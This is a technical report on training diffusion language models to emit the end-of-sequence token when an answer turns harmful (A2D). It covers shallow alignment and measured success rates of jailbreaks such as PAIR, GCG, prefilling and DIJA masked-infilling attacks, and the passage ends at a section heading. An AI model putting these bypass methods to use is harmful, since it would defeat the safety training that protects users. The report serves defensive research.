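# Training language models to stop at harmful output: how end-of-sequence defenses work and where they fail

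## How a model writes text and how it stops

An end-of-sequence defense is a kind of safety training for language models. Nearly every language model has a special token that marks the end of a text. The defense trains the model to produce this token whenever the text in progress turns harmful, so that the answer breaks off. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example. It applies the defense to diffusion language models, which fill in a text in any order instead of writing it from left to right. Whether such training can work depends on how a model produces text and on what the end token already does without it.

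### Tokens and left-to-right generation

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. LLaDA, the diffusion model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), has a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens. For a given position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of code then picks one.

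Most language models work from left to right, one token at a time. Researchers call them autoregressive, and they remain the norm, as Dieleman (2026) notes in *Continuous diffusion language models*. If c is the prompt and y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the response, a left-to-right model splits the probability of the whole response into a product:

$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

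Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and every token before it. Suppose the prompt asks what the cat did, and the response is "The cat slept all day." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the response has six. As an illustration, the model might assign 0.6 to "The", then 0.9 to "cat", 0.5 to "slept", 0.4 to "all", 0.8 to "day" and 0.9 to the full stop. The product, about 0.08, is the probability of the sentence. The model computes the probabilities for the third token before "all day" exists, and no later step changes "slept".

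At the seventh position, the most likely token is the end-of-sequence token, written [EOS]. The code around the model selects it and stops generating tokens.

### Masked diffusion

A diffusion language model does not write text in a fixed order. There are several kinds, but in this report the term means the masked kind unless otherwise noted, because LLaDA and most of the safety research use it.

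Training starts from a finished text. The training code draws a masking rate λ at random between 0 and 1, then hides each token with probability λ, independently of the others. The model has to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones, on both sides of each gap. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log q_\theta(x_i \mid x_\lambda)\right]$$

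Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x_λ for the partly masked text and q_θ(x_i | x_λ) for the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position i. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, in which a token adds almost nothing when its probability is close to 1 and adds more as that probability falls. Take the cat sentence with λ = 0.5 and the mask on "cat", "day" and the full stop. If the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11. They add up to 2.41, and dividing by λ gives 4.82. The division compensates for heavily masked texts contributing more terms to the sum than lightly masked ones.

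Because the masking rate λ can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, training covers texts ranging from nearly blank to nearly complete. Older masked language models used a fixed rate. Nie and colleagues point out that with a varying rate, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, so minimizing it fits a proper generative model. When developers later train the model to follow instructions, they mask only the response and leave the prompt visible.

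Generation runs the other way. It begins with a row of masked positions, often called the canvas, whose length someone has to fix in advance. At each step the model computes probabilities for all the masked positions at once. The code then selects some of those positions, chooses a token for each and commits it, which means that later steps treat it as given. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, keep predicting and committing strictly apart, and the distinction matters: a token can be the model's top prediction at some position for several steps and never get committed there. With six positions and two commitments per step, the cat sentence could come about like this:

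| Step | Canvas after the step |
| --- | --- |
| Start | ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ |
| 1 | The ___ ___ ___ ___ . |
| 2 | The cat ___ ___ day . |
| 3 | The cat slept all day . |

When the model fills in "slept", the end of the sentence is already there and has shaped the prediction. Filling two positions in one step can produce mismatched words, because the model computes the probabilities for each position without taking into account the token chosen for the other. If "slept all day" and "left that day" were both likely, one step could produce "left all day".

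*Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists three common rules for selecting which positions to fill. A program can choose the positions where the top token has the highest probability, where it leads the second most likely token by the widest margin, or where the whole distribution has the lowest entropy, meaning the least spread. All three rules fill the easy positions first and use them as context for the hard ones. A program can also select positions at random or go left to right.

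### The model and the decoding program

The decoding program is the code that selects positions, chooses tokens and commits them. A left-to-right model always fills the position after the last token, so its decoding program only picks a token and checks whether to stop. For a diffusion model, the program also sets the length of the canvas, the number of steps and the order in which it fills positions.

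The rule for committing tokens can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Nie and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and changed only this rule. The model solved 72.0% of the problems when the program chose at random which predictions to commit, but only 12.9% when it committed the most confident ones first. The score was 73.8% when the program divided the canvas into blocks of 32 positions, finished each block before starting the next, and went by confidence within each block. The model's parameters were the same in every case, so anyone who controls the decoding program, including an attacker, can influence the output regardless of how the model was trained.

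The same three rules gave 52.3%, 64.7% and 64.4% on the base version of LLaDA, which had not been instruction-tuned. Confidence-first decoding helped there, so something in the instruction tuning must have made it harmful. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the large number of [EOS] tokens in the tuning data.

### Two jobs for one token

The [EOS] token marks the end of a text and also serves as padding. Training code processes examples in batches, and every example in a batch must have the same length, so the code usually adds [EOS] tokens after a short response until it is long enough.

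In a left-to-right model the padding does no harm, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones and the loss excludes the padding. A diffusion model attends in both directions, and the padding counts as part of the response, so the training code masks it and the model must predict it. Nie and colleagues designed it this way so that a model with a fixed number of positions could give short answers. The model fills the leftover positions with [EOS], and the decoding program removes those tokens afterwards.

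As a side effect, [EOS] becomes a very safe guess near the end of the canvas. Let F(m) be the share of training responses with m tokens or fewer. Position i holds [EOS] exactly when the training response has at most i − 1 tokens, so a well-trained model given a blank canvas should assign [EOS] a probability of about F(i − 1) there. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, trained a version of LLaDA to check this and found a close match. If 52% of training responses have 200 tokens or fewer, [EOS] has a probability of about 0.52 at position 201 before any text is written. This is higher than any other token's probability, and the gap grows further right. A program that commits confident predictions first will therefore fill the end of the canvas with [EOS] almost immediately.

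The run of [EOS] then spreads leftward. Once every position from r onward holds [EOS], the model is in effect looking at a response with fewer than r tokens, so the probability of [EOS] at an earlier position i rises from F(i − 1) to F(i − 1)/F(r − 1). Suppose 30% of training responses have 90 tokens or fewer and 52% have 200 or fewer. The probability of [EOS] at position 91 starts at 0.30. Once [EOS] fills the tail from position 201, it rises to 0.30/0.52, or about 0.58, which makes [EOS] the most likely token there. The positions between 91 and 201 come to favor [EOS] for the same reason, and the longer run then raises its probability further left. Liu and colleagues prove this under the assumption that the model's probabilities match the training frequencies exactly. No real model meets that assumption, but real models seem to behave in much the same way. In an example from Kim and colleagues,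 a request for a factorial function in Python produced a working function on a canvas of 128 positions, but on a canvas of 1,024 it produced the word "Sure," and then a long string of [EOS].

Kim and colleagues also measured the damage by tuning the base version of LLaDA twice on the same data. The version trained with [EOS] as padding solved 0.9% of problems from the MATH benchmark on a canvas of 1,024 positions, with answers averaging 1.4 tokens. The other version, trained with a single [EOS] at the end of each response and a repeating cycle of seven other padding tokens after it, solved 34.3%, with answers averaging about 286 tokens. Decoding in blocks also limits the damage, since the tail stays masked until the earlier blocks are complete. This is presumably why Nie and colleagues, who used blocks of 32, found that canvas length hardly affected LLaDA's score.

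The [EOS] token is already common as padding and as an end marker, and a diffusion model can readily put it in many positions at once. This is a defect in ordinary answers but a reason to choose [EOS] for a safety method. Jeung and colleagues say they used it in A2D because it is familiar to the model. [EOS] does not stop generation by itself; the program running the model does. The usual program for a diffusion model continues until it has filled every position, while the one Liu and colleagues propose stops once no gaps remain to the left of the first [EOS].

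### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and responses, including harmful requests paired with refusals. Many add preference training, which uses two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

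Such models tend to refuse with a stock phrase. Wang and colleagues found that 97% of instruction-tuned LLaDA's safe responses to one set of harmful requests followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." They also measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that end in a response judged harmful, in this case by another language model. The rate was 86% for the base version of LLaDA and 1.3% for the instruction-tuned version. For Dream, another diffusion model, the rates were 66% and 1.9%. The tuned models rarely gave responses judged harmful to plain requests, but not all of the gap is due to refusal training, because the tuned versions differ from the base versions in more than their refusals.

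A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful response from a model despite its safety training. It may disguise the request or supply part of the answer. Supplying part of the answer is a particular problem for refusal training, because the model is trained on examples of refusing from the first word and learns little about what to do when a harmful response is already partly written.

### The test models and the market

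Jeung and colleagues tested A2D on three open models, all small by current standards. One is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. Its developers trained it from scratch as a diffusion model on 2.3 trillion tokens, then tuned it on 4.5 million instruction pairs without any preference training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added preference training in *LLaDA 1.5*, using 350,000 preference pairs and a method called VRPO. The method addresses a problem specific to diffusion models, which is that the exact probability of a response can't be computed in practice and the usual estimates are noisy. The resulting model, LLaDA-1.5, scored 4.7 points higher than LLaDA on GSM8K.

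To build Dream, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025, *Dream 7B*) started with the parameters of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters, and retrained it on 580 billion tokens to fill masks. A defense that works on both LLaDA and Dream has therefore worked on at least two models with separate origins. Success on both LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 is weaker evidence because those models are closely related.

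Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) have since scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA on 12 trillion tokens.

Companies also sell diffusion models, though left-to-right models still dominate. The clearest commercial example in late 2026 is Inception's Mercury series. Dozens of enterprises had put Mercury 2 into production by September for uses such as search, voice and coding, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. Mercury 3, released on October 19, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* lists web navigation, tutoring and customer support among its early uses. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) places it level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's low- and mid-tier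 models, so its selling point is speed and price more than ability.

Google also has a diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, with open weights that businesses may use. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) describe it as experimental and recommend the left-to-right Gemma 4 where quality matters most. DiffusionGemma starts from random placeholder tokens instead of masks, and Inception did not specify in its launch announcement whether Mercury 3 uses masks. Results from LLaDA and Dream may therefore not carry over unchanged to either model.

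## Deciding which attacks the defense must stop

An end-of-sequence defense is an output-distribution defense, meaning that it changes the probabilities a model assigns to tokens but not the decoding program. It has a fair chance of stopping an attacker who supplies text and then lets generation run normally. If the attacker edits the output partway through or replaces the decoding program, the model's probabilities may no longer determine the output. What an attacker controls therefore matters more to the defender than how clever the attack is.

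### What the attacker controls

Broadly, the attacker's power grows from the top of this table to the bottom:

| What the attacker controls | Example | Access needed to carry it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request | PAIR, ReNeLLM, GCG | A text box |
| The opening of the answer | Prefilling | An interface that accepts a partly written answer, or the weights |
| Any part of the answer, with blanks between | DIJA | An interface that accepts masked positions inside an answer, or the weights |
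| Half-finished output | Inserting a token between steps | The running program |
| The decoding program | Changing how it selects or commits tokens | The running program |
| The weights | Fine-tuning on harmful examples | The weights |

PAIR, ReNeLLM and GCG all attack through the request, which every chatbot user controls. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request over several rounds, guided by the target's replies. ReNeLLM also rewrites the request, then embeds it in another task. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, which makes the attack hard to prepare, but the resulting string is ordinary text that any user can send.

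In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. This takes almost no skill, and it still works on recent models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 prefilling strategies on 50 models from six providers, with a main test set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests. A strategy counted as successful if any of five variants worked, which raises the success rates. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% with Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was more resistant, but an attacker who tried all 23 strategies still succeeded on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

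An attacker can sometimes prefill an answer without having the weights. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to developers as a way to enforce a format or skip a preamble. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept a prefilled answer, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software company Agno. A company that hosts its own model can block prefilling at the interface, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights.

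DIJA, an attack Wen and colleagues designed for diffusion models, extends prefilling to the whole answer. The attacker submits text with masked positions in it, such as "[text] ___ ___ [text] ___ ___", and the model fills the gaps. A left-to-right model has no direct equivalent, since it cannot take account of text that comes after a gap. Blocking this kind of input is less attractive than blocking prefilling, because Jeung and colleagues list interactive infilling among the applications of diffusion models, and a service that offers infilling has to let users put text around the blanks.

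The next two rows of the table cover attacks that interfere with generation itself. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes work by Yamabe and Sakuma in which a single affirmative token, inserted at an intermediate step, could steer the rest of the answer. Left-to-right models have a milder version of the problem. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out that someone who generates many answers under varied sampling settings has a considerable chance of getting a harmful one. Researchers have paid far less attention to this kind of access than to requests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the attack literature, counted 712 papers that mention jailbreaking and 44 that mention manipulation of decoding and generation, even though it defined the latter fairly broadly. A defender who picks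 tests from the popular benchmarks is therefore unlikely to encounter these attacks.

An attacker with the weights can retrain the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained left-to-right model, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps. A2D is also applied by fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning could plausibly undo it. An end-of-sequence defense on a model with open weights can therefore stop only attackers who do nothing more than supply text.

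### Success rates before the defense

Jeung and colleagues measured five attacks on the three diffusion models before applying A2D. They used the first 160 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, allowed answers of 512 tokens and averaged three runs. They also ran the attacks other than DIJA on two left-to-right models, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

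| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | 14.6 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 77.5 | 70.6 | 11.0 | 42.5 | 11.9 |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 47.5 |
| Prefilling | 69.6 | 67.7 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| DIJA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 84.4 | n/a | n/a |

The three diffusion models differ widely under PAIR, where the attacker controls only the request. PAIR succeeded in 11.0% of attacks on Dream and 77.5% of attacks on LLaDA. Under prefilling, the gap between them shrinks to less than six points, and under DIJA, Dream does slightly worse than LLaDA. Dream's ability to refuse requests gives it almost no protection once part of the answer is in place, so a developer who tested it only with PAIR would overestimate its resistance to the other two attacks.

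Dream's results are also quite similar to those of Qwen-2.5, the model it derives from. The two are within a point of each other under PAIR and six points apart under ReNeLLM. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that what a model derives from can matter as much for these attacks as whether it generates text by diffusion.

Absolute attack success rates don't transfer well between papers. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 1.3% for plain harmful requests to LLaDA, compared with 14.6% for the fixed prompts here, but they used different requests and much shorter answers. Answer length alone makes a difference. Jeung and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded less often against LLaDA-1.5 as they shortened the canvas, and they chose 512 tokens because it gave consistently high rates. That length is sensible for testing a defense, but it also makes the untreated models look worse than they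 would in short exchanges.

### White-box or input-level

Jeung and colleagues call an attack black-box if it manipulates only the prompt, as PAIR and ReNeLLM do, and white-box if it enforces part of the output or intervenes during decoding, as prefilling and DIJA do. Many security researchers use "white-box" for a stronger kind of access. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks, sorts attacks into those that only query the model, those that query it with help from a surrogate model, and those with full white-box access. A user who is allowed to write part of the answer and nothing else does not fit any of these categories.

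Later papers classify DIJA in different ways. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) divides attacks on diffusion models into input-level attacks, which include DIJA, and trajectory-level attacks, which directly manipulate intermediate states. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* groups DIJA with inserting tokens partway through generation, in a separate category called "generation-flow" access, and warns that this category is not directly comparable with the usual ones.

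Calling DIJA a white-box attack overstates what a successful defense against it proves, because DIJA doesn't require full access to the system. It needs no gradients, weights or view of the intermediate steps. The attacker submits a partly filled canvas, and the standard decoding program fills each blank with a token that the model predicts. Any harmful content in the blanks has to come from the model's probabilities, which A2D changes. An attacker who rewrites the canvas between steps can override those probabilities, however well the developers trained the model.

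"Input-level" is therefore the more accurate label for both prefilling and DIJA when we judge an output-distribution defense. Such a defense should stop both of them, as well as rewritten requests, but stopping all of these is not evidence that it stops the attacks in the lower half of the table. The label is less useful for determining who can carry out an attack. DIJA can't be used against a service that accepts only a request, so a company running one might reasonably care more about PAIR.

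### Shallow alignment

Prefilling works because refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues named this shallow safety alignment and measured it by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version at each position of a harmful answer.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v at some position, and q(v) is the probability from the base model, then

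$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge.

Suppose only two tokens can start an answer to a harmful request, "Sorry" and "First". The safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. Now suppose the context already contains twenty tokens of a harmful answer, and the next token can be "then" or "and". If the safety-trained model gives them 0.5 each and the base model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. Safety training has hardly changed the probabilities at that point, so the two models will continue the answer in much the same way.

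Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, then computed the divergence at each token of those answers for Llama-2 and Gemma, two families of left-to-right models. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. They then gave the safety-trained models the first few tokens of the harmful answers and let them continue. The attack's success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

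The opening words can also lead a model to refuse. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and a model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

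Reinforcement learning does not fix the weakness left by training a model on example answers that refuse from the first word. Developers score answers the model generates, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the training almost never penalizes what the model would do after a harmful beginning.

Attackers who control only the request can exploit the same weakness. Searches such as GCG usually look only for a request that makes a compliant opening likely, on the assumption that the rest of the response will follow. An attacker who can prefill the response writes that opening directly.

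Qi and colleagues' models are now old, but the 2026 results of Struppek and colleagues show that newer models still have the problem. It is not inevitable, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a version that presents the material in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged version also resisted prefilling better.

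Even when alignment is shallow, a model's activations seem to contain the information that its answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the activations of left-to-right models partway through harmful answers. The signal of harmfulness was weak at the ordinary words of the answer. It was strong when the researchers inserted one of the special tokens that normally introduce the model's turn and read the activations there, and it grew clearer as the answer got longer. Ordinary training doesn't connect this information to the output, but its presence is encouraging for a defense that tries to make the connection with [EOS].

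### Shallow alignment in diffusion models

A diffusion model doesn't have to generate the first tokens of an answer first. Jeung and colleagues therefore asked whether the effect of safety training fades during generation, regardless of the order in which the model fills in the tokens.

They took 150 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, and had the base version of LLaDA write a harmful answer to each. They then rebuilt each answer one token at a time. If x is the prompt, S is the set of positions already filled and i is the next position to fill, the quantity they computed was

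$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_S)_i \,\|\, q^{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_S)_i\big)$$

where y_S stands for the harmful tokens already in place. They did this for the instruction-tuned LLaDA and for LLaDA-1.5, in three decoding orders: left to right, most confident position first, and random. In all three orders, and for both models, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell off quickly.

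This may explain why DIJA succeeds. The safety-trained model refuses early in a generation, but by the middle it behaves much like its base version. DIJA skips the early stage by starting from a canvas that already contains several stretches of harmful text, which resembles a canvas from the middle of a generation.

Some of the decline would probably also occur with harmless text. As a canvas fills up, the remaining words become easier to guess, and two good models will agree on them whether or not one has learned to refuse. Measuring harmless answers the same way would separate the two effects. The measurement also covers only the LLaDA family. The attack success rates are better evidence that the late agreement is dangerous, since they show what the models write from a partly filled canvas, and they include Dream.

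A year later, Wang and colleagues addressed the same question by studying refusals. When LLaDA and Dream refused, the words "sorry" and "can't" typically became the top prediction within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. To test whether the step or the position mattered more, Wang and colleagues fixed a short compliant phrase in the blank 128-position output before generation began and varied its position. Placing the phrase at the very start raised LLaDA's attack success rate from 1.3% to 93.9%, and placing it three quarters of the way along raised the rate to 29.7%. For Dream, the same placements raised the rate from 1.9% to 74.1% and 5.1%, respectively.

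So text that is present from the first step affects the output wherever it is placed, but the beginning of the answer is still the most sensitive position, especially in Dream. A fixed refusal had the opposite effect on the base models. It lowered base LLaDA's rate from 86.3% to 7.7% when placed at the start of the canvas, and to 41.9% when placed three quarters of the way along.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues committed a single refusal word as soon as it was the top prediction at a chosen step. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but doing it after about step 8 had very little effect.

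### Whether diffusion models resist jailbreaks anyway

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that generating text by diffusion gives a model some built-in resistance to jailbreaks designed for left-to-right models, whereas the findings above suggest that diffusion models are unusually fragile. In their test on 100 harmful requests, GCG succeeded 16% of the time against LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% in earlier work against Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model. On HarmBench, PAIR succeeded 33% of the time against LLaDA and 2% against Dream. AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated search, succeeded 8% of the time against LLaDA and 1% against Dream. Every attack they tried succeeded less often on the diffusion models than on GPT-4o.

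Their explanation is that generation has many steps and each one tends to move the text toward a refusal. At each step they drew several samples from the model and checked them for refusal phrases. The share without any such phrase, which they treat as a distance D from safety, fell over the course of generation under GCG. They then assume that every step shrinks the distance by some factor α below 1. If an attack leaves the distance at δ with t* steps still to go, it follows that

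$$D_{\text{final}} \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t$$

With δ = 0.8 and α = 0.9 at every step, an attack with 30 steps remaining ends with a distance of at most 0.8 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.03. The proof is just repeated multiplication, so the argument depends on the assumption. The evidence for it is a downward trend in a keyword count, but an answer can contain the word "illegal" and still be harmful.

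Even taken at face value, the formula is consistent with shallow alignment. With only 5 steps left, the same numbers give a bound of 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47. A request-only attack starts from a blank canvas and has to get through all the early steps, where Jeung and colleagues found that the safety-trained model differs most from its base model. Prefilling and DIJA start from a partly filled canvas, so a model that rarely starts a harmful answer can still readily complete one.

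The difference between predicting a token and committing it matters here as well. Under GCG, He and colleagues saw compliant words appear early and later give way to a refusal. The program had presumably predicted those words without committing them, so it could still revise them. It cannot revise text that an attacker has placed on the canvas. Predictions can also change for the worse. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal signal appeared at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the program committed a refusal token in only 4.1% of them. It committed one in 98% of safe answers, where the signal lasted nearly three times as long.

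The two groups' results for PAIR on LLaDA still conflict. Both used requests from HarmBench, but He and colleagues report a success rate of 33%, while Jeung and colleagues report 77.5%. He and colleagues used answers of 128 tokens, a quarter of the length that Jeung and colleagues allowed, and the attack succeeds more often with longer answers. They also used all 400 requests instead of the first 160. The method of judging may matter even more. When He and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, their figure rose from 33% to 70%.

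Diffusion also probably doesn't fully explain the low rates. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B differ from LLaDA in their training data and safety tuning, which could account for much of the gap in either direction. In Jeung and colleagues' own comparison, PAIR worked better against LLaDA than against Llama-3.1, and about equally well against Dream and Qwen-2.5, so the results don't suggest a general advantage for diffusion. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes whether safety is fundamentally easier or harder to enforce in these models as an open question. Any built-in resistance would help mainly against attacks on the request, and DIJA succeeds more than 80% of the time on all three models, so the defender must still rely mostly on training.

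## Training a diffusion model to answer harm with the end token

A2D trains a masked diffusion model to fill every gap in a harmful answer with [EOS] instead of the missing word. The rest of the training, including the masking, and the way the model later generates text stay the same. Jeung and colleagues applied A2D to LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream after the models' developers had finished tuning them, because the developers had not published their alignment procedures in enough detail to include it from the start. A2D was therefore added to whatever refusal training the models already had.

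### The harmful set and the retain set

The training data consist of two sets from BeaverTails. The harmful set pairs harmful prompts with unsafe answers. The retain set contains only safe answers, some to harmless prompts and some to prompts that are harmful or look harmful.

A model trained only on the harmful set could bring its loss to zero by predicting [EOS] at every position for any prompt, which would make it useless. The retain set penalizes this. If a model gives [EOS] a probability of 0.95 at every position, it has at most 0.05 left for the right word, so its loss at each masked position in a safe answer is at least −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

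The training data include safe answers to harmful prompts so that the model has to use the visible part of the answer to determine which target applies. If every harmful prompt came with an unsafe answer, the model could reach a low loss by looking only at the prompt. An attacker who disguised the request would then face little resistance, however harmful the text on the canvas became.

When the canvas is blank, the model sees only the prompt. A model minimizes cross-entropy by matching the frequencies in its training data, so if 70% of the pairs with a certain kind of prompt have unsafe answers, the ideal initial [EOS] probability for such a prompt is 0.7. That probability should move toward 0 or 1 as words appear.

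The retain set preserves ordinary behavior but does not improve safety by itself. Fine-tuning LLaDA on safe answers alone raised the success rate of fixed harmful prompts from 14.6% to 44.0%. Jeung and colleagues report no run of A2D without the retain set, so the argument for including it rests on how the loss works, not on a measurement.

### One training step

For each pair in a batch, with prompt x and an answer y of L tokens, the training code draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets the mask rate to

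$$\lambda = (1-\epsilon)\,t + \epsilon$$

where ε is a small minimum that keeps the rate above zero. The code then masks the answer at that rate and sets the targets. If the pair belongs to the harmful set, the target at every masked position is [EOS]. If it belongs to the retain set, the target is the original token, as in ordinary training.

Take an answer of six tokens, written here as w₁ to w₆, and a mask that happens to fall on positions 2, 4 and 5:

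| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answer | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |
| What the model sees | w₁ | ___ | w₃ | ___ | ___ | w₆ |
| Target if the pair is harmful | none | [EOS] | none | [EOS] | [EOS] | none |
| Target if the pair is in the retain set | none | w₂ | none | w₄ | w₅ | none |

The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and these targets at the masked positions. With M for the set of masked positions, z for the partly masked answer and y*ᵢ for the target at position i, its mean is

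$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log q_\theta(y^{*}_i \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the answer is harmful and the untrained model assigns [EOS] a probability of 0.05 in each of the three gaps. The mean loss is then the negative logarithm of 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.95 in each gap, the mean loss falls to about 0.05. The standard diffusion loss divides a sum by λ instead of taking a mean, but the two losses differ mostly in scale. Before training, the sum over the three gaps is 8.99. Dividing it by λ = 0.5 gives 17.97, and dividing that by six positions gives 3.0 again.

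The optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, and the next batch begins.

In ordinary data, a word never follows [EOS], but in the target row for the harmful pair, [EOS] has to appear between w₁ and w₃. A2D in effect gives [EOS] a third meaning, in addition to "the answer ends here" and "this position is unused".

### Any order and any step

A decoding program can reach a half-finished answer by many routes, and a defense that has only seen left-to-right fragments might fail on the others. Random masking deals with this by making every possible set of visible positions a possible training case. Ignoring the small ε, the probability that one particular set of k positions stays visible in an answer of L tokens is

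$$\int_0^1 \lambda^{L-k}(1-\lambda)^k \, d\lambda = \frac{k!\,(L-k)!}{(L+1)!}$$

There are L!/(k!(L−k)!) sets of k visible tokens, so the chance of having exactly k visible tokens is 1/(L+1), whatever k is. In the six-token example, each count from zero (a blank canvas) to six has a one-in-seven chance. Within each count, every arrangement is equally likely.

The defense should work whatever order a program fills positions in, because each step produces an arrangement of filled and unfilled positions that the training covers. It should also work at any step, because training includes canvases with a lot of text as often as canvases with little, whereas ordinary refusal training has its effect mostly at the start.

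Random masking can't be the whole explanation, though, because plain refusal training on a diffusion model uses it too. In refusal training, the text left visible after masking is part of a refusal, so the model learns to complete a refusal that has already started. A2D leaves parts of a harmful answer visible and trains the model to predict the end token in the gaps, which prepares it for DIJA, where harmful text also surrounds the gaps. Refusal training on the same dataset left DIJA's success rate against LLaDA at about 80%, while A2D reduced it to 1.3%.

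Training also covers far fewer masks than the formula may suggest. A 200-token answer has about 10⁶⁰ possible masks, and ten passes through the data use only ten of them. Nearly all random masks are also scattered, while DIJA's blanks and ordinary block-by-block decoding leave long, continuous gaps, so the protection depends on the model generalizing from scattered gaps to continuous ones. This is reasonable to expect because diffusion models already do it when they generate ordinary text, and the DIJA results suggest that it happens.

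Generation also produces a kind of canvas that never occurs in A2D's training, where the visible tokens of a harmful answer are always its original words. Once the program commits the model's first [EOS], the canvas has an [EOS] among harmful words, and the model has to fall back on what it learned from padding, which is to put more [EOS] beside an existing one. Liu and colleagues showed that this spread depends on the model attending to the [EOS] tokens it has already committed. When they blocked that attention in LLaDA, the run of [EOS] at the end of the canvas stopped spreading and the model solved a problem that it had previously cut short. The spread ruins long ordinary answers, but it probably helps A2D complete a refusal once it has started one.

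### Nothing marks where the harm begins

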